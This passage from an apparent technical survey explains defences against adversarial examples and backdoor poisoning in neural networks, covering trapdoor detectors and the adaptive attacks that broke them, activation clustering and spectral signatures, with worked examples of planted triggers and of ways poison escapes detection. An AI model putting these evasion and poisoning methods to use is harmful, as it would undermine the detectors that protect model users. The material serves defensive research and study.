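A pixel with a value of 100 becomes 115 under a pattern value of 250. The defender then trains the model to label ordinary images correctly and to assign any image containing a label's trapdoor to that label. In the experiments, at least 97% of images with a trapdoor received that trapdoor's label.

An attacker who wants a certain label searches for a small change to the image that produces it. The trapdoor is one such change and works on almost any image, so a search that follows the gradient tends to end up near it. The model is no harder to fool than before. Nearly all attacks on the trapdoored models succeeded more than 90% of the time when nobody checked the activations.

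The check compares an input's latent representation with the trapdoor's signature S, which is the average latent representation of many images containing the trapdoor. If g(x) is the latent representation of input x, their cosine similarity is

cos(g(x), S) = (g(x) · S) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖)

The cosine similarity between an input's activation vector and a trapdoor signature is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling every activation does not change it. The detector flags an input if its similarity to the signature of its predicted label is above a threshold.

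As a small example, suppose that the latent representation has three activations, the signature is (4, 0, 1), and the model chooses the protected label whenever h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is positive. With a threshold of 0.8, four inputs give the following:

| Input | Activations | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of another class | 1, 2, 5 | −2 | 0.40 | Other label |
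| Ordinary image of the protected class | 1, 5, 1 | 5 | 0.23 | Protected label, accepted |
| Attack that ends near the trapdoor | 8, 1, 2 | 7 | 0.99 | Protected label, flagged |
| Attack that ends elsewhere | 1, 6, 2 | 5 | 0.23 | Protected label, accepted |

The attack in the third row activates the neurons much as the trapdoor does, so the detector flags it. The attack in the last row gets the same wrong label, but its activations resemble those of a genuine member of the class. The defence therefore depends on attackers not finding inputs like this one.

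### How trapdoors did against existing attacks

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a set of 1,283 faces. They used six attacks, including one designed to get around masked gradients and one that uses no gradients. With a trapdoor for every label, the detection rate was 94% to 100% at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.04%.

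The same comparison did not clearly separate attacked from ordinary images when the model had no trapdoors, so the signal came from the planted weakness. This also explains why high-confidence attacks, which had defeated local intrinsic dimensionality, did not evade trapdoor detection. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0 to 50, the detection rate fell below 2% for local intrinsic dimensionality but stayed above 97% for trapdoors. Attacks optimized for higher confidence seem to follow the planted shortcut more closely.

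Removing the trapdoors did not help attackers either. An attacker who knew the exact trapdoor pattern could train a copy of the model to forget it, then craft adversarial images on the copy, but those images fooled the trapdoored model at most 6.7% of the time. Images crafted on a model trained only on clean data fooled it at most 3% of the time. This low rate surprised Shan and colleagues, because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data.

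Shan and colleagues also prove that if an attacked input has nearly the same latent representation as an image with the trapdoor, the attack will very probably succeed. The trapdoor is therefore a reliable way to fool the model, but there may be others. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and rely on the six attacks to show that they usually do.

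### Taboo Trap

Taboo Trap, which Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, also changes the model during training. The defender trains the model to keep its activations on ordinary data within set limits, rather than planting a weakness in it. An input that pushes an activation past its limit sets off an alarm. For example, if a neuron's limit is 5, an attack that raises its activation from 4.6 to 5.3 sets off the alarm.

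Taboo Trap flags any input whose activations leave the permitted range, so unlike trapdoor detection, it does not need attacks to converge on one known pattern. But an attacker can still look for an input that is misclassified while every activation stays within its limit. Narrow limits also restrict how the model can distinguish ordinary classes.

A later certified version guarantees detection for changes up to a certain L-infinity size if the test data has the same distribution as the training data. This is a stronger claim than a detection rate on known attacks because it also covers untried attacks within that limit.

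### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already tested ten detectors, including the subnetwork, against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters.

The subnetwork detected 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner then used their own, stronger attack without adapting it to the detector. The best subnetwork they could train detected 81% of these images, with a false positive rate of 28%. They found the training difficult and sensitive to its settings, so a better version may be possible. But the drop from 99% shows how much a detection rate can depend on testing with a weak attack.

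The attacker with full knowledge evaded the subnetwork completely. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 change increased 34%, from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it, but people still could not tell the images from the originals.

Two of the other detectors also used hidden activations. One used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to look for unusual combinations of activations after each convolutional layer. Its designers reported an 80% detection rate with no false positives for its first stage. Carlini and Wagner measured a 56% detection rate against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, with a 40% false positive rate.

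The other detector measured how close an image's latent representation was to those of training images with the same label, reasonably assuming that an adversarial example should fit its wrong class poorly. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial examples fitted their new class better than the original images fitted the correct one. The detector worked better on MNIST, where evading it raised the mean L2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

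Another supposed signature turned out to be a property of the dataset. A detector that examined the principal components of the images themselves worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always zero, and typical attacks make them slightly positive. An attacker could evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared. Since Dense-Layer Analysis also did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, its MNIST results may be weak evidence of how well it works on other images.

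Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on one detector, which switches neurons off at random and measures how much the predictions vary, left 60% of the images detected. They traced the failure to a badly chosen objective rather than to the detector's strength. With suitable objectives, they defeated all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

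### A partial break of the trapdoor defence

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) assumed a white-box attacker and kept the original L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The defence had an AUROC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini's first attack reduced it to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. An improved attack reduced it to 0.02, which means that an attacked image looked less like the trapdoor than an ordinary image did in about 98% of random pairs. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the attacked images. A defender could try flagging images with unusually low similarity to the trapdoor, but an attacker who knew about this rule could aim for an ordinary level instead.

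The work took two and a half hours, including reading the code. Shan and colleagues had already tried an adaptive attack with the same formulation as Carlini's first one, but it failed. Carlini could not explain why. The difference probably lay in details of how they ran the attack.

The defence also failed against an attacker who had the model but did not know the signature. The detector works because ordinary attacks on a trapdoored model drift towards the trapdoor, but this also lets an attacker easily estimate the signature from the activations those attacks produce.

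Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and agreed that they effectively broke the basic defence. They also proposed comparing only a random selection of neurons, which the defender can keep changing, and planting several trapdoors for each label. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded almost 90% of the time against the basic defence. The success rate fell to about 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors alone had little effect.

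The two changes together reduced the attack success rate to below 40% when the attacker had to estimate the signature. An attacker who can retry with other images would still soon succeed. Shan and colleagues called the results preliminary and expected stronger attacks. Carlini did not test the amended version.

### Four detectors in 2021

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun, Carlini and colleagues tested trapdoors, Dense-Layer Analysis and two other detectors that nobody had yet broken. Their attacker knew both the classifier and the detector.

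Bryniarski and colleagues argued that earlier adaptive attacks had made detectors look stronger than they were. These attacks usually combine two aims, getting a wrong label and looking normal to the detector, in a single score. The search can then use up the permitted change on one aim while failing at the other. For example, an image might look far more normal than it needs to but still get its correct label. Their own attack, which has two versions, is designed to avoid this problem.

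An attack counted as successful only if the image got a specific wrong label, chosen at random, and passed the detector. This is harder than producing just any wrong label. The table gives the better result of the two versions at each setting. The second column shows the highest success rate from the original evaluations.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
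|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-Layer Analysis | 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

The limits use the L-infinity norm, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that sees a transformed image. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels. Of the four detectors, it was the only one tested on ImageNet. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a simpler classifier, so their result for it is less direct than their results for the other three.

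Their main result is that, at a limit of 0.031 and a false positive rate of 5%, the classifiers' accuracy fell to 0% and none of the four detectors caught any of the attacks. At the smaller limit, Dense-Layer Analysis caught 17% of the attacks at the same false positive rate. It caught more than half when it was allowed to flag half of all ordinary images, but few systems could accept so many false alarms.

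The 5% setting is stricter than the one Sperl and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, where the individual alarm models usually flagged between 16% and 25% of ordinary images, so Dense-Layer Analysis is somewhat less sensitive here than in the original tests. But at the larger limit, the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time even with a false positive rate of 50%, so a rate between 5% and 50% would not have made the detector effective.

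The trapdoor results are most telling at a false positive rate of 50%, where the detector flags every image that looks more suspicious than the median ordinary image. It still missed 92% or 93% of the attacks, so those attacked images looked more normal than the median ordinary image. The paper's text gives an attack success rate above 99.9% for this setting, which does not match its table.

Bryniarski and colleagues describe the trapdoor defence with the random selection of neurons that Shan and colleagues added after Carlini's first break, which suggests that the amendment did not withstand a stronger attack. Bryniarski and colleagues sent their images to the designers of trapdoors and of Dense-Layer Analysis, who confirmed that the attacks had worked. Most of the attacks took only a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

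### Why the original adaptive tests were too optimistic

Sperl and colleagues had run their own adaptive test. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and needed a mean L2 change 62% larger than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the mean L2 change rose from 0.14 to 5.06. They called this a significant improvement in security.

But the attack searched for at most 100 steps in each of 5 rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,000 steps in each of 20 rounds on MNIST. The large change on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a strong detector.

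The 2021 results support this explanation. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 0.031 gives an L2 change of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. Bryniarski and colleagues' changes to CIFAR-10 images at the larger limit were therefore at most about 34% of the mean L2 change that Sperl and colleagues had measured, assuming both groups used pixel values from 0 to 1. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have used different classifiers, but the gap is large.

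### A signature of the search

The original and later tests measured different things. Let M(x) be the set of inputs within the permitted distance of image x that the model mislabels, and let S be the set of inputs that match the detector's signature. A test with existing attacks measures how often the images they find lie in S. The detector is secure only if all of M(x) lies in S, because an attacker needs only one mislabelled input outside S.

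Existing attacks can be a very unrepresentative sample of M(x). They start from an ordinary image and follow the gradient towards a wrong label, so they tend to end in similar regions and disturb the activations in similar ways. A detector trained on their images learns to recognise these regions. The trapdoor defence makes the attacks even more alike by planting a trapdoor in the model that they tend to converge on. Neither approach removes the other mislabelled inputs, and an attacker who knows what the detector recognises has a reason to search for them.

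Both kinds of detector may still catch an attacker who uses a standard tool and does not know about the defence. Trapdoors are better suited to this than Dense-Layer Analysis, because they had a detection rate of at least 94% on CIFAR-10 with 5% false positives. However, the defender would need to keep the defence secret, and Carlini showed that hiding only the signature is not enough.

### Training the detector against adaptive attacks

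A defender can respond by adding evasive images to the detector's training data, as Metzen and colleagues had proposed in 2017. During training, they generated new attacks on the classifier and detector together, varying the importance of fooling each one. The attacks changed as the detector did, which could have kept training from converging, but it was stable in practice. Carlini and Wagner describe training the subnetwork only on ordinary attacks, so their result does not directly apply to this hardened version.

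*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) returns to this idea and takes the 2021 attack into account. It treats the problem as a game in which the attacker changes the image to make the detector's error as large as possible, and the defender changes the detector's parameters φ to make it as small as possible. In simplified form:

min over φ of the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of error(φ, x + δ) ]

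The method trains the detector on images found by an iterative attack such as PGD, because solving the inner problem exactly, which would give the worst possible attack for every image, is intractable. The training therefore protects against attacks about as strong as the one it used, but a better search may still find inputs that the detector misses.

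## Activation clustering of poisoned training data

NIC and trapdoors screen inputs one at a time, whereas Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed cleaning a training set by clustering the activations its examples produce. They describe this as the first method of finding backdoor poison that needs no trusted data. They assume that the attacker can add training examples with false labels but cannot influence how the defender trains the model. An open-source IBM library, documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), includes the method.

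### Two routes to the same label

Suppose an attacker puts stickers on photographs of stop signs, labels them "speed limit" and adds them to the training set. The trained model then gives the same label to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. The real speed limit sign has the features of its class, such as a printed number, while the altered sign has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker that overrides them.

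A small example shows why the difference is visible in the latent representation but not in the label. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons that respond to a number, an octagon and the sticker, respectively. The model computes number − octagon + 3 × sticker, and answers "speed limit" if the result is positive and "stop" if it is negative.

| Input | Number | Octagon | Sticker | Result | Label |
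|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit sign | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign | 1 | 5 | 0 | −4 | Stop |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Speed limit |

The results for the two inputs labelled "speed limit" are close, 4 and 5, but their activation vectors are 6.4 apart. The triggered stop sign's vector is only 3 away from the ordinary stop sign's. Chen and colleagues saw the same arrangement in a real network, where the activations of poisoned digits lay close to those of genuine digits from their original classes.

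### The algorithm

1. The defender trains a model on the whole suspect data set.
2. The defender runs every training example through the model and records its latent representation.
3. The defender groups these vectors by label.
4. Within each group, independent component analysis (ICA) reduces every vector to ten numbers. ICA looks for a few underlying signals that are as statistically independent of each other as possible.
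5. The k-means algorithm with k = 2 splits each group into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
6. The defender decides whether either cluster is poisoned.

The reduction in step 4 matters because distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added, which makes near and far points hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues got better results with ICA than with principal component analysis, and roughly equal results with six, ten and fourteen components. On MNIST, using only the last hidden layer worked better than including earlier ones.

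K-means always returns two clusters, even for a class without poison, so step 6 has to separate poisoned classes from clean ones. Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for doing this.

Exclusionary reclassification trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to label the excluded examples. If l of them get the label they had in the data set and p get the most common other label, the score is l/p. Chen and colleagues recommend treating the cluster as poisoned if the score is below 1. For example, if the new model labels 140 of 150 excluded "speed limit" images as stop signs and 2 as speed limits, the score is 0.014. The most common other label also shows which class the poison came from, in this case stop signs.

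The relative size rule takes less computation because it doesn't need a second model. If the defender believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class, any cluster below that share is suspicious. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), the released software sets the limit at 35%.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For example i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b(i) its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

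s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of the class is the average over all examples. It approaches 1 for tight clusters that lie far apart and is near 0 when the clusters run into each other. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. For MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of each poisoned digit and labelled it as the next digit up, so the attack targeted all ten classes. For LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, they added an image of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. For Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. They used exclusionary reclassification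 to pick the poisoned cluster.

| Data | Poisoned share | What they clustered | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | Activations | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| MNIST | 10% | Raw pixels | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| MNIST | 33% | Raw pixels | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| LISA | 15% and 33% | Activations | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10% | Activations | 100% | 100% |

The activation results on MNIST were nearly identical at 15% and 33% poisoning. Clustering the raw pixels was less accurate than removing nothing, which is already 90% accurate when 10% of the images are poisoned. The network had evidently learned to separate poisoned images from clean ones while learning the backdoor.

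The method also worked when the poison came from several classes. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. k-means separated the poisoned images from the genuine ones with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the class by digit. Accuracy was 100% for LISA's varied class of warning signs, which was poisoned with both stop signs and speed limit signs.

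The film review result may be partly due to the trigger, an invented word that appears nowhere else. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three models for program code and got much worse results. With 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 scores were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5, and scores varied considerably with the clustering settings. Flagging every example would give an F1 score of 0.33 at that poisoning rate.

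### Repairing the model

Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, the obvious remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster method. They restored the poisoned examples' source labels and continued training the existing model on them. On MNIST, this took 14 epochs (passes through the data) on the relabelled examples only, while training a new model took 80 epochs on the full data set.

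In a model trained with 33% poisoned data, the repair reduced each class's error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. Relabelling requires knowing the correct source class, so it is simplest when all the poisoned examples in a class come from the same one.

### A clean class of 1,000 images

If a class contains 1,000 genuine images and no poison, k-means could plausibly split them into 300 and 700, since it divided the clean 4s in MNIST in that proportion. The MNIST split had a silhouette score of 0.09. When Chen and colleagues excluded a cluster of clean 4s and trained a new model, the model still labelled 86% of them as 4s, and the reclassification score was 15.47. At those rates, about 258 images in an excluded cluster of 300 would keep their label, and about 17 would get the most common other label.

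| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Size, limit of 15% | 30% is above 15% | Keep all images |
| Size, limit of 35% | 30% is below 35% | Remove 300 genuine images |
| Silhouette, threshold of 0.12 | 0.09 is below 0.12 | Keep all images |
| Exclusionary reclassification | 258 / 17 is about 15, above 1 | Keep all images |

The clusters are the same in every row, so the rule alone determines whether the defender discards 300 good images. A poisoned class can also produce almost the same clusters. The poisoned warning-sign class in LISA split into 29% and 71%, again with a silhouette score of 0.09. Neither cluster size nor silhouette score distinguished the two classes, but exclusionary reclassification did, because the poisoned cluster scored 0.

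Chen and colleagues compared the rules on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version:

| Measure | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

The size rule separates these poisoned and clean classes only if the limit is between 29% and 30%. At 35%, it flags all the poisoned classes but also two clean ones. A silhouette threshold of 0.12 flags no clean classes but misses two poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues write that the silhouette score was consistently higher when a class was poisoned, but the warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, so even comparison with a trusted clean sample would not have revealed the poisoning in that class.

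Exclusionary reclassification, the method Chen and colleagues recommend, was right every time. Some of its published scores don't match the percentages beside them. For the clean warning signs, the paper reports that the new model gave all the excluded images their own label, but a score of 5.83 is possible only if at most 85% of them got it. The scores of clean and poisoned classes are far enough apart that such errors probably don't affect the conclusion. But the test had only ten clean classes, far fewer than the 1,000 classes in a data set like ImageNet. A rule that wrongly flags a quarter of clean classes would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten.

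### Backdoors in normally trained models

A model can also have a backdoor that nobody planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model give the wrong label, while people still see the original class. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models from the Internet (40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two program-analysis models), with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, made the network assign 93.82% of the validation images to the attacker's chosen class.

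Some of the 315 are less surprising than this patch. One type covers half of the image with part of another class's image, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues say such a mixture is very likely to change the label.

They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers they constructed using three CIFAR-10 models mostly succeeded more than 70% of the time on other models with different architectures. Those models had probably learned the same superficial features from the same images.

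Tao and colleagues then tested whether silhouette scores reveal natural triggers in ImageNet models. They calculated the score for sets of clean validation images, and again after adding triggered images. The two groups of scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. They attribute this to natural triggers using features the model already associates with the target class. A triggered image then produces much the same activations as a genuine member of the class, so the difference that activation clustering relies on disappears.

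Chen and colleagues designed the method for a different task, removing poisoned training examples, which a normally trained model doesn't have. The high scores of the clean sets are still a problem for that task, because a defender who applied a fixed threshold to ImageNet data could flag many clean classes. Tao and colleagues tested only the silhouette rule, but exclusionary reclassification would probably not help either, because a new model trained on the same data is likely to have the same weakness.

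Retraining is more promising than cleaning the data. Tao and colleagues generated patch triggers for a CIFAR-10 model and trained it to resist them, which cut the success rate of such patches from 94.99% to 26.93%. The model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. The training barely affected triggers that cover half the image.

### Small poisoning rates

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, poisoned samples made up at least about 9% of the target class. On LISA, the team could not create a working backdoor with 10% or less, so an attack too small to detect might also have been too small to work. Other attacks need less poison, so this limit does not offer general protection.

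A simplified calculation shows why small amounts are difficult for k-means, which tries to make the total squared distance between examples and their centres as small as possible. Suppose the clean examples of a class form a round cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. A share ε of the class is poisoned and forms a similar cloud at distance D. Separating the poison reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)D², while cutting both clouds in half reduces it by about 0.64σ². k-means will therefore tend to find the poison only if

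ε(1 − ε)D² > 0.64σ²

For k-means to separate poisoned images from clean ones, their mean activations have to be at least 2.7 standard deviations apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, 8 if 1% is, and 25 if 0.1% is. Below these distances, k-means splits the clean images between the two clusters and leaves the poison mixed in with them, so no decision rule can then isolate it.

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports an attack that poisoned 0.4% of the training set, or about 4% of the target class if the ten classes were equal in size. The silhouette scores of all ten classes were between 0.307 and 0.343, and the poisoned class did not stand out. The low poisoning rate may not be the only reason, because the attack also used an unusual type of trigger.

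All ten scores are also far above the recommended threshold of 0.10 to 0.15, so that rule would have flagged every class. The scores are probably higher because this test used fewer dimensions, reducing the activations to two principal components instead of ten independent components. When k-means cuts a single round cloud in half in ten dimensions, a typical example is about 4.3σ from the members of its own half and 4.6σ from the others, which gives a silhouette of roughly 0.06. The same calculation gives about 0.3 in two dimensions, so a threshold chosen for ten components doesn't work for two.

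Activation clustering can also miss very large amounts of poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), which tested a combination of clustering and a score based on singular vectors, found that the 35% size rule flagged nothing when half of the target class in CIFAR-10 was poisoned.

### Classes with natural subgroups

Chen and colleagues suggest why the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s did not split by digit. A network must learn the difference between the source and target classes to label clean images of both correctly. It doesn't need to learn differences within a class, so these should show up less in its activations.

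Later evidence suggests that networks often learn such differences anyway. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. They reduced each pair's latent representations to two dimensions and split them using k-means with k = 2. The clusters matched the original classes so well that a linear classifier trained on them was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test set. The subgroups were still visible after 1,000 epochs of training.

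The effect depends on the network and on how different the subgroups are. Yang and colleagues found it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and Chen and colleagues used a variant of VGG for the traffic signs. In a CIFAR-100 vehicle class, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses and trains. Yang and colleagues also reduced the dimensions with t-SNE, which emphasises local groups, so ICA might not have separated the classes as clearly.

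A rare subgroup within a clean class is the most likely cause of a false alarm. If 15% of the images in the class show buses and the rest show bicycles, k-means may put the buses in a small, distinct cluster, which both the size rule and the silhouette rule would flag as poison. Exclusionary reclassification could also fail, because a new model trained without the buses may label them as trucks.

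Removing such a cluster can harm the model. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) also clusters each class in a network's feature space, but it does so to find subgroups on which the network performs poorly. Further training can then improve performance on those subgroups. A defender who mistook one of these clusters for poison would delete the examples most needed to improve the model.

Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that a person look at a flagged cluster before deleting it. For images, they show a mosaic of the cluster's images at small size, or the average of all of them. For text, they list the most typical words, and in the poisoned film reviews these included the trigger along with "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. Even if the trigger is too faint to see, a person can notice that a cluster labelled "speed limit" is full of stop signs. Inspection helps much less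 against a clean-label attack, where every poisoned image matches its label.

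## Spectral signatures in poisoned training data

Activation clustering can miss poison that makes up a small share of a class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed removing the examples that lie farthest along the direction in which a class's latent representations vary most. They assume the attacker can add mislabelled examples and knows how the victim will train the model, but does not train it. The name "spectral signatures" comes from the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which gives the amount of variation along each of the representations' main directions.

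### Scoring examples along one direction

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records every example's latent representation r.
2. For each label, the defender subtracts the class average r̄ from the representations.
3. The defender computes the top singular vector v of the centred representations. This is the direction, with length 1, along which they vary most.
4. Each example gets the score τ = ((r − r̄) · v)².
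5. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the most that the attacker could have poisoned.
6. The defender trains a new model on the rest.

A representation's score depends only on its distance from the average along v. If v is (0.6, 0.8), the centred representations (3, 4) and (4, −3) both lie 5 units from the average, but their scores are 25 and 0.

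The method removes images from every class without checking whether the class contains poison. If a defender allows for 500 poisoned images in each CIFAR-10 class, the algorithm discards 750 from every class, including the nine that the attacker did not poison.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, with ε below one half. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned examples spectrally separable if some threshold along v has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples beyond it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones within it. More than half of the examples beyond such a threshold are then poisoned. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold exists if

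‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the two groups' means and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The means must therefore be 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, 11σ if 5% is, and 24.5σ if 1% is.

The proof uses the covariance of the mixed class. If Δ is the difference between the means, this covariance is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

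The last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. If the means are far enough apart, the variance is larger in this direction than in any other, so v must point largely along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then shows that few examples fall on the wrong side.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. A defender cannot check the condition directly without knowing which examples are poisoned.

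### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class and marked each with a single pixel, a small X or a small L. The table gives some of their results. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data gave triggered images the target label.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean-trained model |
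|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The method left the largest number of poisoned images where the model had learned the backdoor least well, but these were too few to reinstall it.

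Judging by the singular values, the method probably worked because the poison supplied a new top direction. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes to the bird class, the largest value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884.

The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poison, so the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class to test whether more natural variety would hide the poison. The method still removed every poisoned car from that class in all eight runs.

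Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where the method removed the most poison on average. A real defender could not choose a layer this way, although they say many of the later layers also worked.

### When ordinary variation hides the poison

Suppose that 5% of a class is poisoned and that the poisoned mean lies 3 units from the clean mean. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 3², or 0.43, to the variance along the direction between the two means. If each group has a variance of 0.25 in that direction, the total is 0.68.

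Now suppose that ordinary images have a variance of 4 along another axis, perhaps because their backgrounds differ. The top singular vector then lies along that axis. If clean and poisoned images have the same spread along it, the scores don't distinguish them, and removing 7.5% of the class removes about 7.5% of the poisoned images. This happens even though the poisoned and clean means are six standard deviations apart along the axis that separates them. The means would have to be about 8.9 units apart for the top singular vector to lie along that axis instead.

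The added variance is roughly proportional to the poisoned share, so the method can fail abruptly as the attacker uses less poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, observed this with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures removed all the poisoned images when there were 250, but only one when there were 125. The smaller attack still succeeded 84.3% of the time. Small amounts of poison can also be enough to attack models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to these models, reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

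The effectiveness of spectral signatures also depends on the defender's choice of network. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, tested the method on 18 attacks with faint triggers, each using 500 to 600 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They specified the target class and used the method to remove 1,000 images from it. This removed 50% to 100% of the poisoned images with a wide ResNet, but 17% to 98% with a compact one that had fewer filters per layer. Removing 1,000 images at random would remove about 18% of the poisoned images, so against some attacks on the compact network the method did no better than chance.

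A poisoned group may also fail to stand out because it barely differs from the clean one. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the target class contained 100 poisoned images with no visible trigger. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images but found none of the poisoned ones for most pairs of source and target classes.

### SPECTRE

A defender who knew the covariance of the clean images could whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, dividing by the clean variances of 4 and 0.25 leaves a variance of 1 along the background axis and 2.71 along the poison's axis, so the top direction is now the poison's axis.

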